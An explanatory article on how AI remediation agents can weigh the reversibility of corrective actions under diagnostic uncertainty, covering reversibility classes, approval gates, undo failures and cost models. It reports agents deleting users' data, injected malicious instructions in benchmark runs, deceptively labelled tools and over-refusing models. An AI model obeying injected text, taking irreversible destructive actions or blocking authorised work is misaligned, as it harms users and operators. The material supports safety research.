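# How an AI should weigh reversibility when choosing corrective actions under uncertainty

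## What a remediation agent does and what it means to undo an action

A remediation agent is an AI system that detects, diagnoses and corrects faults in a running system, such as a website, a chemical plant or a trading platform. Operators have long automated parts of this work with scripts, which run the same steps whenever a given alarm goes off. Newer agents use a large language model to read logs and measurements, infer the likely cause, and choose an action to address it.

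Such agents are already on sale. Microsoft offers one for its Azure cloud that can restart services, add capacity and change security settings. Depending on its settings, the agent either waits for a person to approve each change or makes the change at once. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for incidents in production, meaning the live systems that customers use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an agent that proposes an exact operation, names the resource it would affect and lists the steps for reversing it. That agent runs nothing until someone approves. Most research systems don't make changes themselves. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models and found 14 that only advise, six that investigate on their own but cannot change anything, and two that can make changes within tight limits.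 So researchers know far more about how well agents diagnose problems than about what happens when they act.

### The repair loop

A remediation agent detects that something is wrong, diagnoses the likely cause, acts, and verifies whether the system has recovered. If it has not, the agent repeats these four steps, using the failed action as further evidence. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists eight stages because it counts sorting the alerts, planning, approval and learning from the episode separately, but the order is the same.

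Microsoft's documentation describes an agent responding to an alert about high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, finds no recent software release, retrieves a record of a similar incident that a restart resolved, and proposes a restart. An engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, memory falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. The agent has verified that the symptom is gone, but it has not confirmed a diagnosis, and neither it nor the engineer has learned why the memory filled up. If the program has a leak, the alert will return.

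Acting on a system also changes the evidence about what is wrong with it. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook for engineers who keep large services running, warns that a test on a live system can alter the results of the next test. For example, turning on detailed logging to study a slow service may slow it further, and the engineer then cannot tell whether the original fault is getting worse or the logging is causing the extra delay.

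### Why a diagnosis is a set of probabilities

One symptom usually fits several causes. A timeout that a customer sees can start in the application's own code, another service it depends on, a new release, a network rule, or software that retries failed requests too often. Faults also spread between components. Eshun and colleagues note that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause, and Zhao and colleagues add that the affected downstream component can look more abnormal than the one where the fault began. The agent's diagnosis is therefore a set of probabilities over the possible causes, which it revises as evidence comes in.

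*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes one such revision. An agent working on a benchmark fault was considering whether the software was waiting for its database or was busy inside the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code. Processor activity rose during the incident, so the agent shifted its support from the first explanation to the second. It then named memory pressure in the inventory service as the fault, which matched the benchmark's answer. The processor evidence supported the shift, but faults other than memory pressure could have caused the same rise.

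How far to trust an agent's diagnosis depends heavily on the kind of fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes tests in which one published agent was 93% accurate on faults in application code and 41% accurate on resource saturation, where a machine runs out of a resource such as memory or processor time. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) tested agents on a simulated appliance and found that they typically needed more than one attempt to identify the fault. In roughly half of their turns, the agents chose checks meant to confirm a suspicion, which is generally a poor way to tell rival causes apart.

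Some of the evidence comes too late to help. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage in six years (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a configuration file, and the software that routes traffic failed when it loaded the larger file. The database produced a new file every five minutes, but at first only some of its machines had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers took this for an attack, which seemed even more likely when Cloudflare's status page, hosted outside the company's network, went down by coincidence. The team began investigating at 11:32 and became confident that the file was the trigger only at 13:37. By 14:30 an earlier version of the file was in place and most traffic was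 flowing. An AI agent reading the same measurements would have seen the same misleading pattern.

### Stopping the harm and removing the cause

Cloudflare's engineers had already reduced the damage at 13:05, half an hour before they were sure of the trigger, by letting two of the affected services bypass the current version of the failing software. This was a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces the harm without necessarily removing the cause, whereas a repair removes the cause. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a release of payment software that never clears its memory. The program stalls, checkouts retry, and the retries add to the load. Restarting the program helps for a while. A rollback, which returns software, configuration or data to an earlier version, removes the cause by taking the faulty release out of service.

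Google's handbook tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the root cause, for instance by diverting traffic from a broken site or switching off part of the service. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* proposes that teams judge themselves by "time to mitigate" rather than "time to fix", because engineers can build broadly useful mitigations far more easily than they can speed up diagnosis. A few mitigations need hardly any diagnosis. In the ambiguous industrial incidents that *Gather or Act?* (2026) analyses, for example, switching to a backup channel helps whichever of the two possible causes is responsible.

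Three more terms describe how an agent limits what it changes. A snapshot is a copy of the state saved before an action so that it can be restored, such as a copy of a settings file made just before editing it. The blast radius of an action is the set of systems, data and people it can affect if it goes wrong. Restarting one server affects that server's users, while a faulty network-wide setting can affect everyone. Google also applies the term to incidents, where it covers the locations and systems affected and how important the broken parts are to users. A minimal intervention is the action that changes the least while still having a fair chance of stopping the harm, such as switching off one faulty feature and leaving the rest of the site up. Without the requirement of a fair chance, doing nothing would always qualify as the minimal intervention.

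### What counts as undoing

An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the prior state before others have acted on the change. For example, switching off a setting is reversible if an operator can switch it back on. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) breaks exact restoration into three requirements. The prior state must be fully recorded. Whoever is acting must already have the power to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. If an agent can make a change at night but needs an engineer to reverse it in the morning, the change fails the second requirement and is not reversible.

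A compensable action cannot be undone exactly, but it can be made up for with a bounded amount of money or effort. For example, a shop that charges a customer twice can refund the second charge. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of an email that needs a correction and a booked ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message.

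An irreversible action has effects that nobody can either restore or make good at a bounded cost. Deleting the only copy of a file is one; both of those papers also put completed financial settlements here. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot lower the cost of an action already taken, because the cost comes from what the action did to the world. The remedy they see lies in changing the tools, for example by building in ways to compensate, or in putting off the irreversible steps. (Finer scales, with four or five grades, split these classes further.)

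The same command can fall into different classes depending on the state of the system when it runs. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, written after AI agents had deleted users' data, points out that deleting a server full of customer records may lose them for good if no snapshot or backup exists. With a recent copy, the loss is much smaller. But keeping a copy of an email doesn't help once the wrong person has read it.

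An edit that is harmless to reverse at first may also become harmful to reverse later. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery from an agent's edits to a file, including cases in which someone else had changed the file afterwards. Putting the snapshot back restored the original contents exactly, but in those cases it also erased the other person's work.

### Small changes and reversible changes

The size of a change does not determine whether it can be undone. Deleting a single customer record is a small change, but it is permanent if there is no copy. Operators can reverse a much larger change, such as moving all of a company's traffic from one data centre to another, by moving the traffic back.

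The size of an edit also doesn't show how much of a system it can affect. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to a caching setting that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless, but it crippled YouTube for 13 minutes. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If the second data centre cannot carry the load, moving the traffic back doesn't help the customers who were turned away in the meantime. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility, which is whether someone can restore the earlier state or compensate for the change, from severity, which is how much harm the change can do.

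An agent told to change as little as possible will therefore sometimes choose a different action from one told to prefer actions that someone can undo. Microsoft's agent has a rough safeguard of the second kind. It refuses every delete or remove command, however small the deletion, but may restart or resize whole servers if it has permission. Because the safeguard goes by the command's name, it misses commands that overwrite a table of records, which can destroy just as much as a deletion.

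### A payments service with two possible faults

Suppose an online shop's payments service starts returning errors, and some customers cannot pay. The cause is either a bad software release or a corrupted database of payment records. Both would produce these errors, and the agent cannot yet tell which one it is.

The agent has two possible fixes. It can roll back the release, and if that turns out to be wrong, the shop can install the release again. Or it can restore last night's backup of the database, which would replace the corrupted records with sound ones but lose every record made since the backup. The shop would then have no record of which customers had paid that day or what they had bought.

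Each fix addresses only one cause. If the database is corrupted, rolling back the release won't repair it, and the errors will continue while the agent finds this out. Restoring the database when the release is at fault erases the day's records and leaves the bad release running. In real incidents, a bad release can itself corrupt a database, and a careful operator would copy the damaged database before overwriting it. This example leaves out both complications to keep the choice clear.

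When the evidence points to the release, the choice is easy, because the fix more likely to work is also the one the shop can undo. The choice is harder when the evidence points to the database, because the reversible fix will probably fail. How much should reversibility count against a fix's speed and chance of success?

The case for giving reversibility a lot of weight starts with how often diagnoses are wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an early irreversible mistake limits every later correction, and that common benchmarks make such mistakes more likely by rewarding agents for acting without the evidence they need. But the fault keeps doing harm while the agent is being careful, which is the case for speed. Google reminds its engineers that they do not help users if the system dies while they look for the cause. Where a bug is corrupting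 data, the damage from waiting may also be permanent.

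## Rating actions by how far they can be undone

To weigh reversibility, an agent must know before acting which of its actions it could undo. One precise definition of a reversible action comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in a formal model of the world. In such a model, a state is the set of facts currently true, and an action adds some facts and deletes others. An action is reversible if further actions can restore the state that preceded it.

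Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, study a strict version of reversibility, in which one fixed sequence of actions, called a reverse plan, must work from every state where the agent might take the original action. If an action switches a feature on, whatever its current setting, then switching the feature off restores the original state only when the feature was off to begin with. When the feature was already on, switching it off stops something that should be running. The action is therefore reversible across the states where the feature was off but not across all states, which is why Faber and colleagues make the set of states part of the definition. Even with a limit on the plan's length, deciding whether a reverse plan exists is NP-complete, so it is practical to rate actions before an incident,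 because no known method solves every large case quickly.

Recording the old state before a change makes some actions easier to undo. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the system holds only the number 60, so the agent needs a record of the 30 to restore it. If there was no timeout setting before, the agent has to delete the new one instead, so its record must also show whether the setting existed.

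Even with good records, a yes-or-no answer about whether an action can be undone is too coarse for choosing a repair. It groups a duplicate charge that a shop can refund with a wiped disk. It also leaves out who has permission to run the reverse plan, what resources that takes, and whether anyone saw or used the changed state before the reversal.

### Five classes instead of two

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested limit on what the agent may do alone.

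| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
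| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Never act alone |

An action is rated R1 only if it meets the three requirements for exact restoration, which concern records, authority and outsiders. A change that only an engineer can reverse is R3. A message meant for customers is R4 even if the agent can delete the stored copy, because the customers may have read it.

R3 also includes every change to access, credentials, availability or physical equipment, however easy it is to reverse. This is awkward for a remediation agent because restarting a service, one of the most ordinary repairs, interrupts it and so, if R3 is read literally, would need approval every time. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines actions that need a person's help to reverse with actions rated R3 because of what they affect.

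Their software rates a tool by the broadest thing it can do, and lowers the rating only when the details of a request match a narrow form that someone has listed as safe. A database query doesn't get a lower rating just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, since it can also call functions that write data. An action with several effects gets the rating of its worst effect, and a tool that nobody has rated counts as R4. An organisation can lower some ratings to R1 by arranging for a saved copy, but the software must then confirm before each action that the copy exists, and the old rating returns if copying fails. A saved copy never lowers the rating of a disclosure.

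### How well the labels hold up

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 such servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the worst class. These ratings are draft judgments, which the researchers made with AI assistance, about what each tool could do. They don't measure how often agents cause irreversible damage in practice.

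The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes destroy rather than add, whether repeating a request is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no hints, the default is the riskier answer for all four. Many servers provide no hints, and the programs that connect agents to tools vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

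None of the hints covers whether an action can be undone. The maker of an email tool could truthfully mark it as non-destructive, because sending an email destroys nothing, even though a sent email can't reliably be taken back. The hints also guarantee nothing, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. The protocol's maintainers tell builders to distrust hints from unknown servers and to rely on hard controls, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, wherever they need a guarantee.

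Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes and compared the results with the registry's ratings for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The ratings differed for 118 tools. The hints gave a more cautious rating for 85 of them and a less cautious one for 33, including ten that the registry puts in R4 and the hints mark as read-only. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints translates into R2. For 61 tools, the agent would have to ask a person first under one rating but not the other. Because the registry's labels are drafts, the comparison cannot show which rating is wrong.

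A review of the labels gives more reason for doubt. Sufi examined 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were more cautious for 67 and were less cautious for six. Agreement was good at the ends of the scale, where 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools kept their class. But only one of the 31 tools listed as restorable (R1) in the registry kept its class, which is worrying because R1 is the class in which an agent changes something first and reports it afterwards. Some of the differences arise because it is unsettled whether a change that happens to trigger a notification counts as a disclosure. The review cannot establish how accurate the registry is, because Sufi is one of its authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

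To see how the classes would affect an agent's work, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's makers had planted malicious instructions. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A gate based on the classes, with an added rule against sending data out after reading it, would have paused all 29 actions. A simpler rule of asking before every write would have paused 18. The gate did better only because it treated visits to web pages as a way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted those visits as ordinary reading, the gate would also have paused 18.

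In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. On this evidence, the five classes do not reduce interruptions. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal, so it cannot be used to estimate how much harm the gate would prevent. The runs came from tasks such as banking, travel and customer service, and may not resemble repair work.

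### When an undo erases a colleague's work

An R1 rating depends on an undo procedure that works when someone needs it. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on small files and databases. In all eight file tests where a second writer had made later changes, restoring the saved copy erased them. A more careful procedure, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since, kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge worked best. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded in all four cases where the second writer had changed a different paragraph. In the four cases where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

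Undoing also failed in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The procedure for undoing a commit, which is a saved set of changes, was to step back one commit. When a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, this removed the colleague's commit from the current line of work and kept the agent's. In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the states before the agent's action and after the undo would have reported a perfect recovery.

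Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses and ran only two or four versions of each, so the tests show that such losses happen but not how often. The later edits also came one at a time, so nobody was writing to a file while the undo was running.

Sah and colleagues tested the same problem on a larger scale, with changes that an agent makes to its own settings and tools. Their snapshots covered only the values the agent had changed. This method recovered all 300 cases in which a later change affected a different part of the system, but only 159 of the 300 in which it affected the same part. Limiting a snapshot to what the agent changed therefore protects unrelated work, but the agent still needs a way to handle changes that overlap.

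### Turning ratings into a score

A repair often takes several steps, so the agent must judge the whole plan. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that scores a plan from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is below 0.80. Beforehand, a person records how each tool's changes could be reversed and gives each entry a weight, *w*, to show how confident they are in it. The entries fall into five tiers.

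| Tier | Way back | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another action reverses the change exactly | *w* |
| T2 | The change is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another action reverses the change at some cost | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | None, because the action uses up something for good | 0 |
| T5 | None, because the action sends something outside | 0 |

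The loss in T3 is a number from 0 to just under 1 that represents what is still lost after the reversal, such as a cancellation fee. A plan's score is that of its worst step.

Suppose the agent looking after the online shop's payments service plans a repair in three steps:

- It switches off a discount feature, which it can switch back on. This is T1 with a weight of 1, so the step scores 1.00.
- It rolls back the latest release, which it can reinstall as long as the shop still has a copy. This is T2 with a weight of 0.99. The copy exists, so the step scores 0.99.
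- It cancels orders that are stuck halfway through payment. The shop can place them again, but will have to offer the customers a small discount. This is T3 with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, so the step scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The plan's score is the lowest of these, 0.855, so the plan passes the gate. If the loss on the cancelled orders were 0.15, that step would score 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and the gate would block the plan. Adding an email to customers would lower the plan's score to 0, because the email falls under T5.

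Taking the minimum prevents several safe steps from hiding an irreversible one, but it ignores how losses add up. Cancelling a thousand orders, each with the same small loss, scores the same as cancelling one. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between ways of undoing a plan, never to block a plan. In practice, the score is also closer to a set of classes than to a precise measurement. The 979 plans that the gate approved in one set of tests had only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

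### What the POLAR tests found

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six models in each domain, for 18 model-domain pairs, and attempted 150 runs per pair both with and without the gate. The average reward, which reflects how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 pairs.

The largest gains were in the airline tasks, where the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 and the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and the two strongest each lost more than 0.20. When the researchers compared only matching runs, four gains and four losses were clearly different from zero. All six models are well behind the best ones available now, and the stronger of the six tended to do worse with the gate, so the results give little reason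 to expect that it would help a current model.

The gate plausibly caused the retail losses by blocking returns and exchanges, which many customers ask for. It treated these as sending something outside, and it blocked one model's attempts to process a return 150 times.

The gains may also have come simply from the gate making the agents do less. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses, the T1 entries. The airline's ratings contain no T1 entries, so this version blocked almost every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Blocking nearly every change worked about as well as looking for ways to undo changes, so the tests give no evidence that the scoring itself helped.

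A higher reward does not show that the gate prevented harm either. The reward reflects whether a task ended as it should have, so an agent that changes nothing will do well on any task where the right outcome is no change. The reward also does not separate a wrong booking that the airline can cancel from one that it cannot, although the consequences for the customer are very different. Measuring prevented harm would require judging what each blocked action would have done, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions for this. POLAR also did not carry out the undo sequences it found, so a high score means that a way to undo the action has been written down, but not that it has been tested.

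### Why better planning is not enough

Zhai and colleagues base their claim that better planning cannot reduce the burden of a past action on a short proof about users who change their minds partway through a task. If an earlier action conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse, the agent must do extra work to compensate for it or, where it cannot compensate, leave part of the request unmet. This follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the strength of the argument depends on how accurately the actions were rated.

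A better planner can still avoid having to undo work by waiting to act, and Zhai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that this improves results substantially. They changed the user's request partway through tasks with simulated tools. An agent that undid only the conflicting work scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of its results, while an agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79 and had nothing to undo. An early, correct diagnosis gives a remediation agent the same advantage.

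An agent's tools limit what it can undo. Sah and colleagues had a model write changes to an agent's settings and tools, along with an undo procedure for each change. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 had an undo procedure that failed tests from a range of starting states. The model had up to four attempts to repair each procedure, with general feedback about what had gone wrong, and repaired none. With a larger set of undo commands and the same kind of feedback, it repaired 180. More detailed feedback let it repair 38 of the 48 procedures for which the original commands were sufficient, but didn't help where the necessary commands were missing.

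*CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with a built-in undo. Each tool has one part that saves whatever the undo will need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. A tool for deleting a database first saves a full copy, because the deletion leaves nothing to rebuild the database from. Tools whose actions can't be reversed, such as those that send external mail or make payments, are labeled irreversible when they are added to the system.

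An organisation can rebuild its own tools along these lines but has less control over other companies' systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside systems should let agents prepare and check a change before it takes effect. If a system does not offer this, others may see the agent's change immediately, and the agent can only compensate for it.

### Rating an organisation's own actions

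An organisation can rate its agent's actions before deploying the agent. The safest starting point is to put every action in R4 and move it to a better class only when evidence supports the move.

1. List each action with the settings it will use and everything it will change, including any messages or automatic jobs it sets off. "Run a database query" is too broad to rate.
2. Keep the action in R4 if its purpose is to send something to outsiders, or if it destroys the only copy of anything.
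3. Move it to R0 if tests show that it changes nothing. A read-only label from the tool's maker is not enough.
4. Move it to R1 if the agent saves the full earlier state first, has permission to put it back, and can do so before any outsider sees or uses the change. Test the undo on a copy of the system, from several starting states and after a colleague has edited the same data.
5. Move it to R2 if a known action can make up for the change, and write down the most that this could cost.
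6. Move it to R3 if recovery is possible but needs a person's help or an unknown amount of work. Waghmare and Sufi's rule would also put changes to access and availability here.
7. Give a plan with several steps the class of its worst step. Add up the compensation costs separately, so that many small losses do not go unnoticed.
8. Rate the action again whenever the tool, the agent's permissions or the backup arrangements change. New actions stay in R4 until someone has rated them.

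In the payments example, restoring last night's backup belongs in R4 because it destroys the only record of the day's sales. If the agent first copies the damaged database and has a tested way to put that copy back, the action could move to R1. It would stay there only until customers started paying again, because putting the copy back would then erase their new payments.

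## Choosing a fix when the cause is uncertain

Once an organisation has rated its agent's actions, the agent still has to choose between them. In the payments example, it is unclear whether the fault requires rolling back the release or restoring last night's backup. A standard way to choose is to estimate how much harm each option would do on average and take the one that would do less.

### The cost of each order

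Suppose the costs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows:

- Rolling back the release costs *a* = 5, including sales lost while the rollback runs.
- Restoring the backup costs *b* = 20 in work and lost sales, plus *L* = 200 for the lost records.
- The probability that the database is corrupted is *p*, so the probability that the release is at fault is 1 − *p*.
- If the database is corrupted and the agent rolls back the release first, the corruption may spread in the meantime and do extra damage, *d*.

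The agent tries one fix and, if the errors continue, tries the other. Rolling back first always costs *a*. If the database turns out to be corrupted, the shop also pays for the restoration, the lost records and the extra damage. The average cost is

*a* + *p*(*b* + *L* + *d*).

Restoring first always costs *b* + *L*, because it erases the day's records whichever fault is present. If the release is at fault, the agent must then roll it back as well. The average cost is

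*b* + *L* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Rolling back first is therefore cheaper when

*p* < (*b* + *L*) / (*a* + *d* + *b* + *L*).

If the corruption does not spread, *d* is 0 and the threshold is 220/225, or 0.978. The agent should try the rollback first even if it is 95% sure the database is corrupted, because the attempt costs only 5 and may save 220. If a mistaken rollback lets the corruption do 300 of extra damage, the threshold falls to 220/525, or 0.419.

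| Chance of corruption | Extra damage | Roll back first | Restore first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 71 | 223.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 137 | 222 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 161 | 223.5 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 317 | 222 |

The formulas have no separate term for reversibility. The restoration's permanence counts through *L*, which would be lower if someone copied the damaged database first. The rollback wins because its penalty is low, and it would win by the same amount if it were irreversible but its penalty were still 5.

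### Ranking repairs by probability and cost

When *d* = 0, the threshold matches a rule from decision-theoretic troubleshooting, a method for planning repairs at the lowest average cost. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) applies the method to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. It divides each repair's probability of success by its cost and tries the repair with the highest ratio first. At *p* = 0.3, the ratio is 0.7/5 = 0.14 for the rollback and 0.3/220 = 0.0014 for the restoration. The ratios are equal at *p* = 0.978.

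The ranking gives the best order only if there is exactly one fault, each repair costs the same regardless of what was tried before, and the troubleshooter learns only whether the device works after each repair. Spreading corruption violates the condition about costs, since restoring immediately costs 220 and restoring after a failed rollback costs 520. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 300, an agent using the simple ranking would still roll back first, at an average cost of 317 instead of 222.

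### When a test is worth its price

The agent could first run a read-only test that shows for certain whether the database is corrupted. If the test costs *t* and the agent then applies only the right fix, the average cost is *t* + (1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(*b* + *L*). With *d* = 0, this beats rolling back first only if *t* is less than *pa*. At *p* = 0.3, *pa* is 1.5, or $1,500, and a test that prolonged the outage by a few minutes could easily cost more.

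The test is worth so little because the rollback gives the same information. If the errors stop, the release was at fault, and if they continue, the database is. The rollback costs more than $1,500, but seven times in ten it also repairs the fault. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, build this idea into the method by treating a change to a device's configuration as a way to diagnose the device.

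A test is worth far more when a wrong first attempt does damage. With *d* = 300 and *p* = 0.3, a conclusive test is worth up to *p*(*a* + *d*) = 91.5 to the agent, provided that the corruption does not spread while the test runs. If the agent would otherwise restore the backup first, the limit is (1 − *p*)(*b* + *L*), the chance that the restoration is unnecessary multiplied by the total loss from restoring.

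*AquaMend* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) derives the same limit for a robot that pours liquids and suspects that one of its earlier measurements is wrong. The robot can undo its work immediately or measure the cup again first. A fuller version of the method recovered in 28 of 32 simulated scenarios and cut the average loss by 21.6% compared with restarting the task. It did not do significantly better than decision-theoretic troubleshooting, although 32 scenarios are too few to rule out a modest difference.

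A test has no value if every result would lead to the same action. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proves a version of this for agents whose plans break partway through. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the damage could fall on either side of the point where the best response changes. Suppose a quick check of the payments database could raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 at most. With *d* = 0, the agent would roll back first whatever the result, so it should skip the check, but with *d* = 300 the result could change its choice.

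Real tests are also less conclusive than this one. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that tested a service's connection on the wrong port (a port is a numbered channel on which a program listens). The connection would have failed even on a healthy system, but an agent could take the failure as evidence of a fault.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed the general argument for delaying irreversible decisions in the 1970s, in work on land use. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The averages leave out the chance to learn what the forest is worth before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation,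 uncertainty, and irreversibility*, made a similar argument about development that harms the environment. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

In the payments example, an agent that had to commit to its whole plan in advance and be sure of ending the fault would need to apply both fixes, at a cost of 225. An agent that rolls back and watches the result has an average cost of 71 when *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0. The difference of 154 is the option value of leaving the database alone until the result is in, and equals a 70% chance of avoiding a cost of 220.

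That value depends on learning something. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the payment errors come and go on their own, the agent may be unable to tell whether the rollback worked, and much of the 154 is lost. The information must also arrive while the choice is still open, and it must be worth more than the harm done in the meantime. The OECD chapter gives global warming as a case where waiting avoids one irreversible loss but adds to another. The agent faces the same problem when corruption is spreading.

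The value of waiting also depends on how information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone acts from information that only the irreversible action can produce. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, which strengthens the case for some drilling. A remediation agent also learns much of what it knows by acting, so option value favours actions that reveal the cause while leaving the other fixes available, and does not by itself justify waiting.

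### Waiting and handing over

Waiting has a cost like any other action, and so does calling a person. Heckerman and colleagues include a "service call" in their method, meaning an expert who is certain to solve the problem at a known price. Suppose an engineer could repair either fault and save the records for a total cost of 50, most of it sales lost during the wait. With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0, the agent has three sensible plans:

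- Calling the engineer at once costs 50.
- Rolling back, then calling the engineer if the errors continue, costs 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 20 on average.
- Rolling back, then restoring the backup if the errors continue, costs 71 on average.

The agent should therefore try the rollback alone and leave the database to the engineer. Calling the engineer first would be best only if the engineer cost less than *a*/(1 − *p*), about 7.1.

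If corruption is spreading, it will probably keep spreading while the engineer logs in, so the agent may do better to contain the damage before finding the cause. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can use a limited budget either to tell possible faults apart or to change the situation so that one recovery plan suits all of them. In the payments example, pausing new payments could do the latter. If the pause stopped the spread, *d* would fall to 0 and rolling back first would be right for almost any *p*. At *p* = 0.3, with no engineer available, the pause would be worth up to 90.

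Guo and Wang tested their planner on simulated failures in networks of small services and on a simulated navigation task. Its advantage disappeared when they replaced the situation-changing actions with others that cost the same but did not make one recovery plan work for the different faults. This is good evidence that the idea works in simulations that include situation-changing actions of the original kind, but a real system may have none.

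Some reasons for stopping don't depend on which action has the best expected outcome. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks its own next step, names what is missing and takes a specific step to get it. If the request lacks a detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent cannot confirm the state of the system, it makes one limited check. If the check fails, or the agent lacks approval for a high-impact step, it hands the decision to a person and reports what it has tried. For example, an agent without permission to overwrite the database must ask, even if it calculates that restoring the backup is the best option.

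Their experiments show how easily caution goes too far. They gave seven models 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should have stopped and 24 authorised tasks in which it had everything it needed. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete about seven in ten of the authorised tasks. Telling GPT-4o to be careful raised the share of hazardous tasks it blocked from 53% to 83%, but cut the share of authorised tasks it completed from 79% to 4%. Checks built into the software around the model worked better, blocking 88% to 91% of hazardous actions and letting through 75% to 92% of authorised ones. The last two figures are rough because there were only 24 authorised tasks. The scores also don't account for the length of a pause, which may do the most harm during an outage.

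### Should irreversible fixes carry an extra charge?

So far, the comparison between fixes has used only their expected costs. The main dispute is whether the agent should also add a margin, *M*, to the cost of any fix that cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an agent should never take an R4 action alone amounts to an unlimited margin. If the margin is finite, restoring the backup first always adds *M*, while rolling back first adds it only if the agent has to restore the backup afterwards. Rolling back first is then the better choice when *p* is below (*b* + *L* + *M*) / (*a* + *d* + *b* + *L* + *M*).

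The argument against a margin is that it counts the same loss twice. The formulas already include the lost records and the chance that the rollback will make the restoration unnecessary. Fisher and Hanemann regard option value as a result of a properly structured analysis rather than a separate benefit to add to it. The OECD chapter makes the same point and quotes the economist Myrick Freeman's view that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate option value.

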